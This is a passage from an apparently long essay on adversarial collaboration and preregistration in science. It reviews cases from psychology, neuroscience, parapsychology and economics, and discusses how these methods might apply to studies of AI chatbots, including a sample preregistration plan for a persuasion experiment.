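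Joint design did not guarantee that the findings would replicate. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with a preregistered design in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The replication found the error in the Linda story but not in a matching story about a man called James, and it found no support for Hertwig's explanation. The first of the original experiments had also found no error in the James story, though the later ones had.

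Economists took up the method soon afterwards. *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) tested whether buyers feel the money they spend as a loss or only as a gain they have passed up. This matters because people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which complicates surveys that try to put a price on things like clean air. Kahneman and two colleagues had run one earlier experiment, and a British group had run another. Both groups had rejected the standard theory of consumer choice, but they favoured slightly different alternatives.

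In the working paper, Bateman and colleagues reported that their joint experiment did not decisively settle the question, but the results were broadly consistent with people feeling money spent as a loss, which was closer to the British group's position. Such modest results may be typical of adversarial collaborations.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman made his largest public concession in a dispute about how income affects happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had analysed more than 450,000 answers to a survey of Americans and reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed adults at random moments how they felt, and collected about 1.7 million reports.

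Both findings were widely quoted, and they seem to contradict each other. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) started by agreeing that both results were valid, then looked for an explanation that fit both. They suspected that the levelling off was real but confined to unhappy people. To check, they reanalysed the phone data at different points in the range of happiness within each income band, rather than only at the average.

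Among people at the 15th percentile, who were less happy than 85% of others with similar incomes, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then barely changed. The slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, and the second figure is not significantly different from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, going from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which none of the three had expected.

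They also worked out how the original studies had gone wrong. The 2010 survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment during much of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes to nearly everything, so the answers could identify unhappy people but couldn't show how happy the others were. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness rather than happiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the different patterns among happy and unhappy people.

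This is a good example of adversaries finding something together that neither had found alone, and of a famous researcher agreeing in print that he had overstated his claim. It was a weaker safeguard against bias than the protocol recommends, because the team reanalysed one side's existing data and Killingsworth did the analysis himself. The faster rise among the happiest was unexpected and only moderately significant (p = 0.023), so it needs a fresh test. The effects are also small, since median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The article's subtitle calls the conflict "resolved", but a note in the article explains that Deaton did not take part and should not be taken to endorse the conclusions.

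### Two theories of consciousness

The most elaborate adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is essential to this process.

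The two camps and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, the pass/fail criteria and what each outcome would mean. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

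In the experiment, researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned blood flow in 120 people, measured magnetic fields in 102 and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. At least two laboratories collected the data for each technique. The theorists stayed out of data collection and analysis. For the two techniques that don't need surgery, the neutral teams refined their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

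Each theory got an important prediction wrong. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, and they didn't. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished. The first occurred, but the second was generally missing. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same recordings picked up responses elsewhere in the brain when the image vanished. But activity at the back of the brain did last about as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, and the prefrontal cortex did carry information about what kind of thing people were looking at, as workspace theory predicted.

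Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The article included interpretations from the neutral team and from each camp. The neutral team acknowledged that the experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, not the mathematical or computational idea at its core, so theorists can keep the idea and revise the location. Writing down predictions in advance stopped anyone from denying that a prediction had failed, but it didn't commit them to giving up the theory.

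The quarrel began before the *Nature* article appeared. The team announced early results in the summer of 2023, and that September more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the signatories' first complaint was that it is not a "leading theory" of consciousness and had received more media attention than it deserved. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) made the case at greater length in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, arguing that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge critically and tried to draw constructive lessons for the field.

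The experiment could not have answered these critics, since Ferrante and colleagues agreed that they had not tested the theory's core. The critics also belonged to neither theory's team, and two camps can agree on every detail of a test while leaving out a third group that rejects its terms. Doubts have since spread to theories of consciousness in general. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes an October 2026 article in the journal *Neuron* in which two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, conclude that the grand theories have not proved their worth.

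The adversaries are still using the method. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice. Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, is a co-author.

### A test of precognition

The Transparent Psi Project tested a claim that most scientists think is false. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could sense future events. In one of his experiments, participants chose which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and the computer picked the location at random only after they had chosen. They were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

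Zoltán Kekecs, a psychologist in Budapest, led a team that repeated this experiment with procedures agreed in advance by believers and skeptics. Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project*, published by the Society for Psychical Research, reports that ten laboratories tested 2,220 people in 37,836 trials, with preregistration, pilot testing and independent auditors. Participants were right 49.89% of the time. With that many trials, chance alone typically moves the figure by about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect close to the size Bem reported would have been unmistakable.

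A sister project then showed why one surprising result is not enough, even under strict rules. People tested online scored slightly below chance, which no one had predicted. The researchers preregistered a second study of 127,000 trials and found the same effect, with 49.65% correct (p = 0.013). The effect disappeared in a third study of 217,800 trials, with 50.07% correct.

Some parapsychologists rejected the main result anyway. Patrizio Tressoldi argued that the project should have used selected participants in altered states of consciousness, in which earlier research had found larger effects. Dean Radin argued that obsessive strictness doesn't suit the study of subtle mental effects. Someone could test Tressoldi's objection with a different experiment. Radin's is harder to answer because it would excuse a failure in any well-controlled study. Kekecs and colleagues had acknowledged that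 the effect might be extremely small or depend on unknown conditions. But they could say firmly that this experiment, run this way, is unlikely to produce evidence for precognition, and that bias probably explains the earlier positive findings.

### Politically charged questions

None of these disputes divides left from right. Three others do, and they are better guides to what might happen with AI.

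Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams wrote *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023) together. Ceci and Williams had argued that universities now treat women in science mostly fairly, while Kahn, an economist, had documented inequities in economics. They reviewed research from 2000 to 2020 on people in tenure-track jobs, meaning permanent academic posts and those that lead to them. They found that women did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and letters of recommendation, and had an advantage in hiring. They also found bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, although the pay gap was much smaller than people often claim.

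Splitting the question into six parts made it possible to reach findings that fully support neither political side. Whether grant reviewers score women's proposals lower is a specific question that evidence could settle, unlike the broader question of whether science is sexist. The weakness is that the three collaborators were reviewing published studies, most of which they already knew about or could look up, so they could not commit to predictions before knowing the evidence, as people planning a new experiment can.

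Shauna Bowes and colleagues tested whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals. Many psychologists had thought so, others thought extremists on both sides were more rigid, and others expected no difference. The team came from five universities, according to the University of Pennsylvania, which hosts a program of adversarial collaborations. In two preregistered studies with about 6,200 Americans, the team measured how much people changed their beliefs when they saw evidence. Conservatives and extremists changed less, but the gap between conservatives and liberals was only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals differ, so comparing one random person from each side would show almost nothing about which side is more rigid.

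The gap may be small partly because of how it was measured. In Times Higher Education's *Adversarial collaboration makes feuding scholars work together*, Clark, who helps run the Pennsylvania program, describes a study of whether conservatives are more closed-minded. Adding a more conservative researcher to a group of more liberal ones led to a radical review of the study's questions and scales, because the team realised that the usual scales tended to make conservatives look bad. Preregistration would not have caught this, since a team can preregister a slanted scale, but a collaborator from the opposing side has a reason to notice the slant. This lesson is especially useful for studies of whether AI models lean left or right, because their results depend so much on the choice of questions.

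Accuracy prompts are short reminders to think about whether a news story is true before sharing it. One group of researchers had found that they work across the political spectrum, and another suspected that they do little for conservatives. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), Cameron Martel and colleagues from both groups pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. They ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how they defined a conservative and whom they excluded. In all 70, the prompts improved the quality of the news that Republicans or conservatives shared, but in half, they worked significantly better for Democrats or liberals.

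If the groups had worked separately, one could have reported that the prompts work for everyone and the other that party matters, and both would have had a defensible analysis. Publishing all 70 versions showed readers that the first claim is solid and that the second depends on choices about which reasonable people differ. The groups still disagreed about how to interpret the partisan difference, but their disagreement was much narrower than before.

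### What participants say about it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark wrote to 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, including most of the teams described here, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Only about a third said anyone's beliefs had shifted, and the largest group said it was complicated. Some in that group thought each theory had evolved a little, or that they now knew when each side's intuition holds. One objected to the question, saying scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

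In the survey, nobody said the results supported their opponent's view more than their own, and five people thought their adversary had not changed their views enough given the evidence. Either the results of adversarial collaborations seldom clearly favor one side, or the people whose views lose support seldom recognize it. An arbiter of several projects favored the first explanation, having found that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. But the survey included only three arbiters, and they have an interest in thinking the process is fair.

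Participants were happier with the work itself. Most thought it was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Conflict was rare and usually minor. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those only under particular circumstances. Several said the experience had made them more skeptical of their field, because they had seen how easily a researcher can design an experiment to support an argument.

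All of this evidence comes from people who finished their projects. Isch, Tetlock and Clark found one collaboration whose members had given up on a joint article and published separately, but nobody who had started and abandoned a project replied to them. They probably never heard of projects that collapsed at an earlier stage. The 27 out of 29 figure shows that people who complete these projects tend to value them, but it doesn't measure how often projects fail or how bitter the failures are. The researchers also relied on participants to describe their own changes of mind and the quality of their own work, and two of the three, Tetlock and Clark, are leading advocates of the method.

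### Objections and replies

Ceci, Clark, Lee Jussim and Williams argue in *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) that adversaries should produce better evidence because each side wants to find the flaws in the other's predictions. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose idea of severe testing they borrow, quotes them in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations* as saying that this motivation "should inspire greater confidence in the collaboration's eventual conclusions". The argument is reasonable, but nobody has shown that findings from adversarial collaborations replicate more often than others. There are too few such collaborations to tell, and the Linda experiments replicated only in part.

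Critics worry about who takes part. Participants advise choosing opponents who are open, calm and humble, which makes the project pleasant but may exclude the people whose followers most need convincing. People who suspect their theory would fail also have good reason to decline. If a view's main champion refuses, Isch, Tetlock and Clark suggest inviting a less prominent supporter of it. The design still benefits from a supporter's expertise, but the project loses the famous name that might have reassured doubters.

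Researchers can have substantive reasons for refusing to join an adversarial collaboration. The statistician Andrew Gelman declined an invitation to join the Transparent Psi Project because he thought that preregistration would not fix small effects and poor measurement, and that the effort would be better spent on established psychological phenomena. A team should publish the names and reasons of those who declined, if they agree.

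A second worry is that negotiation produces a compromise that tests neither view, because each side may veto whatever threatens its position. The consciousness project shows some of this risk, since the agreed criteria were lenient and a theory could often pass by succeeding on any one of several features. Both theories still failed on important points. The better remedy is to allow more than one design or analysis. Hertwig and Kahneman each got an experiment of their own, and Martel's team reported both groups' preferred analyses. A study of chatbot persuasion could likewise measure both people's questionnaire answers and whether they vote, if each side regards a different one as the real test.

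Adversarial collaboration is also slow. Most participants found it harder than ordinary research, mainly because of long arguments over definitions and methods. When the University of Pennsylvania last updated its list, only two of its nine main projects had been published and four were still in progress. Some participants replied that the early arguments save time later, in peer review and in the hostile exchanges that often follow publication. This may be true in psychology, where the human mind will change little in three years, but a team that spends three years testing an AI model will report on one that few people still use. Studies of AI therefore need the short deadlines that Mellers and colleagues recommended, or a design the team can agree on once and rerun with each new model.

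The last objection is false balance. Giving two camps equal control can suggest that their views are equally credible, and the signatories of the letter on consciousness thought such publicity had made a bad theory look better than it was. Some participants in the survey disliked the implication that every question has exactly two sides. But the conclusion doesn't have to treat both views as equally credible just because both camps helped design the study. Believers in precognition helped set the rules of the Transparent Psi Project, which found no evidence for it. Still, a collaboration takes enough work that organisers have to decide whose doubts deserve one. A view held by many of the people who will have to live with a policy has a stronger claim to a collaboration than one held by a handful of theorists, even if experts rate both as unlikely.

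## What preregistration fixes in advance and how well it has worked

In an adversarial collaboration, an opponent on the team will object if anyone skews the analysis. Most studies have no such opponent, and their readers can't tell from the published article whether the researchers tried other outcomes, exclusions or tests first. Preregistration gives outsiders a record of the planned analysis to check the article against. It answers the complaint that researchers steered the result only if the record is detailed, the researchers stick to it and somebody compares it with what they published.

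### Registrations, plans and registered reports

The term "preregistered" covers several different practices. The least demanding is a bare registration, which announces a study, its general question and its dates in a public registry. The registry that the American Economic Association opened for randomised trials in 2013 requires little more. Researchers can attach a detailed plan, and about half do, but nobody vets it. A bare registration makes it harder to bury a study with a disappointing result. It would not have stopped the invented team that asked about a candidate in six ways and published the one question that showed a change, because an entry listing "political attitudes" as the outcome covers all six.

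A pre-analysis plan would have prevented this, because it fixes the exact outcomes, exclusions and statistical tests in advance. The team would have had to name one question as the main outcome or hold all six to a stricter significance threshold, such as about 0.8% (5% divided by six). But a plan doesn't oblige researchers to publish their results.

A registered report adds a journal's review to preregistration. Editors and reviewers judge the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and if they approve, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the result. Reviewers can also object to a measure while the researchers can still change it. But the study can't start until the review finishes, and a company may replace the AI model in the meantime.

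The table assumes that the plan is complete and that the researchers follow it.

| Way to distort the published record | Bare registration | Pre-analysis plan | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding that the study took place | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Switching the main outcome | Harder if the entry is specific | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Stopping or continuing because of the results | Usually possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
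| Choosing exclusions and tests afterwards | Usually possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Leaving a null result unpublished | Possible | Possible | Mostly ruled out |
| Using a poor measure | Possible | Possible | Reviewers can object in time |

Psychologists usually mean a plan when they say "preregistration", but economists often don't. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, suspect that many economists don't distinguish between registering a study and writing a plan for it, and so give a study credit for a registry number alone.

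### A sample plan for a study of an AI model

A plan for a study of an AI model needs a few items beyond the usual ones, because the model can change or disappear partway through the study. This invented plan is for an experiment on whether a chatbot can win support for a candidate.

| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that argues for candidate A raise support for A four weeks later, compared with a conversation with the same chatbot about gardening? |
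| Model version | One dated version, which the team reaches through the developer's programming interface because the consumer app may change without notice. The plan lists the version's full name and all settings. |
| Prompts | The plan includes the complete hidden instructions for both groups. Nobody edits them after the first participant starts. |
| Primary outcome | The answer, from 0 to 100, to "How likely are you to vote for A?" four weeks after the conversation. Five other questions are secondary. |
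| Exclusions | Only people who fail an attention check before random assignment. People who quit the conversation early stay in, as do people whose chatbot refused to argue. |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends when 3,000 people have started a conversation, or on 30 June if that comes first. Nobody compares the groups until the last follow-up answer is in. |
| Test | A linear regression of the final answer on the group, adjusting for the person's answer before the conversation, two-sided, with a 5% threshold. The team attaches the code. |
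| Smallest effect that matters | Two points. If the whole 95% confidence interval is below two, the team will report that the effect is too small to matter by this standard. |
| Model changed or withdrawn | Every morning the team sends the model 50 fixed questions. If the developer announces a change, or the answers shift by more than a margin set in the plan, recruitment stops that day. The main analysis uses only conversations with the original version. With fewer than 2,400 participants, the team reports the study as incomplete and writes a new plan for the new model. |
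| Departures | The article lists every departure from the plan and the reason for it, next to the result of the original analysis. |

The sample size follows from the two-point threshold. Suppose a fifth of participants ignore the follow-up, which leaves 1,200 in each group, and that answers vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for earlier answers. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimated effect, is then

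15 × √(2/1,200) ≈ 0.61 points.

That gives the team a 90% chance of detecting a two-point effect. If the chatbot has no effect, the confidence interval should extend about 1.2 points on either side of zero, which is narrow enough to rule out a two-point effect, so skeptics in both camps could learn something from the result. With the minimum of 2,400 participants, the chance of detecting a two-point effect is still about 83%.

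The stopping rule prevents a common form of accidental p-hacking. A team that checks for significance at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as a result is significant, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Ending recruitment because a company has retired the model doesn't raise that chance, provided the company's decision had nothing to do with the results. But if the team decides what to do next after seeing the results, that decision is another researcher degree of freedom.

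Under the exclusion rule, people who quit stay in the analysis. Those who sit through ten minutes of praise for a politician they dislike probably differ from those who leave, so dropping the quitters would undo some of the benefit of random assignment. In the registered laboratory trial of AI and novices, whether one result was significant depended on this choice.

A preregistration should include the analysis code because a plan written in prose can be ambiguous. Röseler (2025) argues in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* that prose-only plans leave room to p-hack even a simple correlation. A team can write its code before recruiting anyone and test it on made-up data. It should also save every conversation, since critics can't rerun a study on a model that no longer exists. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can keep, avoids this problem, but the results may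 be less relevant to the models the public uses.

### Registration without a plan did little in economics

Brodeur and colleagues tested whether preregistration makes a difference, using 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials, published between 2018 and 2021 in 15 leading economics journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

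They looked for results bunched just above the threshold for statistical significance. Dividing an estimated effect by its standard error gives a z-statistic, and the result is significant at the 5% level if z is beyond 1.96. A narrow band around that threshold should contain about as many results just above it as just below. An excess just above suggests either that researchers nudged results over the threshold or that journals rejected those that fell short.

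Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among 3,870 results close to the significance threshold, those from preregistered trials were two percentage points less likely to be statistically significant, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.449). Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were 1.65 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

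This is less surprising given what counted as preregistered. A trial qualified if its authors registered it before it ended, when they might already have seen much of the data. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registering before the trial began, and their results also bunched above the threshold for statistical significance. Many registrations were vague too, promising to measure "health outcomes" rather than something specific like "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention, and in eight articles none of the main estimates concerned a registered outcome.

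Trials with a pre-analysis plan showed less sign of bias toward significant results. Their results near the 5% significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant than those of trials registered without a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when it was only registered.

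That difference is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that plans prevent p-hacking, and it disappeared at the looser 10% threshold. Trials with plans did better than trials registered without them, but not significantly better than unregistered trials, so part of the contrast may come from unusually poor results in the registration-only group. Researchers who write a plan may also be more careful in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues counted any attached document as a plan and didn't judge whether it was complete. They added this comparison late, at the suggestion of colleagues, and call it exploratory.

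There was also not much p-hacking to remove. Randomised trials leave researchers fewer choices than other methods do. An earlier study by some of the same economists found that significant results were 4.72 times as likely to be published when researchers had used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. Plans might therefore help more where researchers have more choices. A test of a model's political slant seems to leave more choices than a randomised trial of persuasion, because the team chooses the questions, the wording and the scoring.

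### Positive results in psychology and medicine

The most striking numbers favour registered reports. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology articles but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

The 96% success rate is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists actually found. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would succeed only 80% of the time. Some of the 52-point gap with registered reports may still reflect the choice of topic, because researchers may prefer that format for hypotheses they think are unlikely or for repeating studies they doubt. A low success rate also isn't good in itself. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that the format reduces publication bias, false positives or both. That seems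 right, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

Ordinary preregistration shows no such gap. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies from the same years that weren't preregistered. Results supported the hypotheses 69% of the time in the first group and 68% in the second. The preregistered studies reported smaller effects on average (r = 0.29 compared with 0.36), but the difference wasn't significant. They were clearly better on sample size. Researchers had calculated how many participants they needed in 55% of the preregistered studies, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 rather than 116.

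This suggests that much of the drop in positive results in registered reports comes from the journal's promise to publish. The figures aren't directly comparable, though. Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each article, which authors are especially keen to support, while van den Akker and colleagues counted many more results. This probably explains why the ordinary studies in van den Akker and colleagues' sample had positive results less often. Two other comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered work, but both included some registered reports.

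Medicine seems to offer a more dramatic case. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

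Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with a rival treatment instead of a placebo. Drug company sponsorship should have made results more favourable, and publication bias is an unlikely cause because most large trials were published in both periods. The best evidence that registration was responsible is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these 25 trials might have been reported as successes.

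But the dates make it hard to credit the registry itself. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before then, so researchers could register them before publication but not before they started. The trials may have benefited from stricter reporting standards in general. Approvals of new heart drugs had also been falling since about 1998, so the drugs may simply have become less likely to work. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the registry's. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones, even after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship.

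### How often researchers depart from their plans

Preregistration constrains researchers only if they follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which version was final or because basic details were missing. Of the 27 studies left, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article didn't fully disclose.

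Some of these departures were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake and disclosed it, as it should have. But undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusions (12 studies), where small changes can easily move a result across the 5% significance threshold.

Later work on larger samples found much the same. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. More than half of the studies omitted a preregistered hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that undisclosed departures from the plan were frequent and that many plans lacked the detail needed to carry out the study. More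 detailed templates did produce better plans.

Other fields and methods do no better. Meta-analyses pool the results of existing studies, and researchers must make many decisions about which studies to include. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* found departures from the plan in all 100 preregistered meta-analyses it examined, typically nine each, eight of them undisclosed. In political science, *Do Political Scientists Stick to Their Pre-Registration Plans?* (Plümper, 2026) reported that most preregistered studies had added, dropped or substantially revised hypotheses. Peter Clayson's team found 385 preregistrations and registered reports for brain-recording studies, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Only 92 had led to a published paper so far, and 15 of those papers followed their plans fully.

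Clayson suspects that busy researchers neglect to report small changes they expect to be harmless, and he doesn't think this is fraud. He says nobody really knows how much many of these changes affect the results. This is the main gap in the evidence, because a count of departures doesn't show whether they helped the authors' preferred conclusion. A good study of a changing AI model may need several departures, but a hostile reader who checks the paper against its preregistration and finds an unexplained one will assume the worst.

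Disclosing a departure takes very little effort. Willroth and Atherton (2024) surveyed journal editors and designed a standard form for reporting departures. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, *Psychological Science* has dropped its preregistration badge and will instead examine preregistered studies more closely, largely because of the evidence on undisclosed departures.

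### A paper on rigour and its missing plan

A particularly embarrassing departure from preregistration came from people who had campaigned for it. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* about 16 new findings from four laboratories that used large samples, preregistration and open methods. They reported that 86% of their replication attempts succeeded, far above the roughly 50% typical of earlier projects, and said this justified confidence in such methods. Protzko's co-authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, and a member of Data Colada, a group known for exposing bad research.

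Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked the article against the project's records. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* explains that the project originally set out to test for a "decline effect", the idea that a finding may weaken merely because scientists keep investigating it, rather than to study the replication rate. It adds that the article's authors had not preregistered the analyses behind that rate, although the article said they had. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, also examined the files and reported in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) that analysis plans from 2018 and 2019 didn't appear to describe the article's main analysis.

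The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the article on 24 September 2024, citing, among other things, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman reviewed the paper for the investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she reports that the authors used "original discoveries" to mean sometimes the pilot studies and sometimes the larger tests that followed, and that only a handful of the pilots seemed to have the preregistrations the article claimed. A more basic flaw in the design was that every finding had received the rigorous treatment, so the article had nothing to compare the 86% with and couldn't show that rigour was the cause.

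In a statement quoted by BoingBoing (2024), the authors said they would correct the inaccuracies and submit a new manuscript. Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, agreed that the problems were real but pointed out that a great many published papers have the same problems and are not retracted. Another commenter was uneasy that the journal had retracted the article partly over issues that its reviewers had raised before publication. Neither point makes the article's claim better supported. The retraction shows that the article was poor evidence for the 16 findings and for rigorous methods, but not that the findings are false or that the methods fail.

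The critics could make their case because the project had left dated records. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), a post on an economics blog, notes that preregistration is apparently what exposed the change of aim. But the plan helped only once two outsiders read it. It hadn't stopped experienced advocates from misdescribing their own work, and neither had the involvement of 17 authors or the journal's first round of review. The episode is usually told as a defeat for preregistration, and Hullman came away thinking that the open science movement may do harm by promoting rituals as a route to solid results.

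### Minimum wages and Medicaid

Two economics studies show what a plan can do when people already disagree along political lines. American economists argued for much of the 1990s about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. David Card and Alan Krueger had found no job losses in New Jersey's fast-food restaurants, and David Neumark and William Wascher had disputed this using other data. Each camp had reason to suspect the other's choices.

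When the federal minimum wage rose in 1996 and 1997, Neumark committed to a detailed set of statistical analyses before looking at the data. He published the results in *Industrial Relations* in 2001, long before economists had a registry for such plans. He found few significant effects in the limited data, but judged the evidence most consistent with job losses among younger, less skilled workers.

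That was close to what he had believed beforehand. Because of the plan, nobody could fairly accuse him of hunting for a specification that agreed with him, which mattered in that dispute. But the plan couldn't make up for thin data. When most estimates are insignificant, a phrase like "most consistent with" depends partly on what the reader expected. Economists went on arguing about the minimum wage for decades.

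The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment had a much better design but still divided people. In 2008, Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and about 90,000 people signed up. The state chose names by lottery, so researchers could compare winners with losers as in a randomised trial. A team led by economists Amy Finkelstein and Katherine Baicker published its analysis plans before comparing the two groups.

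In 2013 the team reported on health measurements taken from about 12,000 people roughly two years after the lottery. Medicaid had no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. It did reduce the share of people who screened positive for depression from 30% to about 21%, and it nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. Opponents of expanding Medicaid cited the first finding as evidence that the program doesn't make people healthier, while supporters cited the others as evidence that it works.

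Both sides quoted the study accurately. Supporters also had good reason to answer that the estimates for the physical measurements were too imprecise to settle much. About 5.1% of the comparison group had high blood sugar. Medicaid lowered that share by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval running from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.6. The data were therefore consistent with anything from Medicaid nearly halving the problem to making it about a tenth worse, so the study found no significant effect but did not show that Medicaid had no effect.

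Because of the plan, hardly anyone could claim that the researchers had picked the depression result because they liked it. People argued instead about better questions, namely whether insurance should protect people's health or their finances, and how large an improvement in blood sugar to expect in two years. But the political camps had not agreed in advance on which outcome would count as success, so each chose its own when the results came out. The two sides are likely to do the same with a study of chatbot persuasion that measures both attitudes and turnout, unless they have said beforehand what each result would mean.

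### Objections and replies

Gelman objected to the precognition project on the grounds that preregistration does not help with small effects or poor measurement, and his objection applies widely. The "preregistered" label may even make matters worse if readers take it as a general mark of quality.

Defenders reply, correctly, that preregistration is a tool for one specific problem. Gelman gives it somewhat more credit, because he thinks a plan makes it harder to get impressive results out of a bad study, so researchers have less reason to run one. *Preregistration and reproducibility*, a 2019 paper by an economist, uses a mathematical model to show that published effects are greatly inflated when studies are small and researchers report selectively, and that preregistration could avoid this. A model can show only that the mechanism makes sense, and the real benefit depends on researchers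 following their plans. A better safeguard for the measure itself is to let an opponent or a registered report's reviewers criticize it before the data are collected.

Other critics fear that plans discourage exploration. Researchers often learn the most from something they didn't expect, such as the finding that happiness rises faster with income among the happiest people. A plan allows such discoveries but requires researchers to say that they came from unplanned analyses, and a new study can then test them. In the online precognition experiments, an unexpected pattern held up in one preregistered repeat but vanished in a larger one, which shows why such tests are worth doing. Brodeur and colleagues mention a proposal by Banerjee and others that would accommodate both planned and exploratory work. A research team would publish a short report with the results of every planned analysis, and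 a separate paper in which it could explore the data freely.

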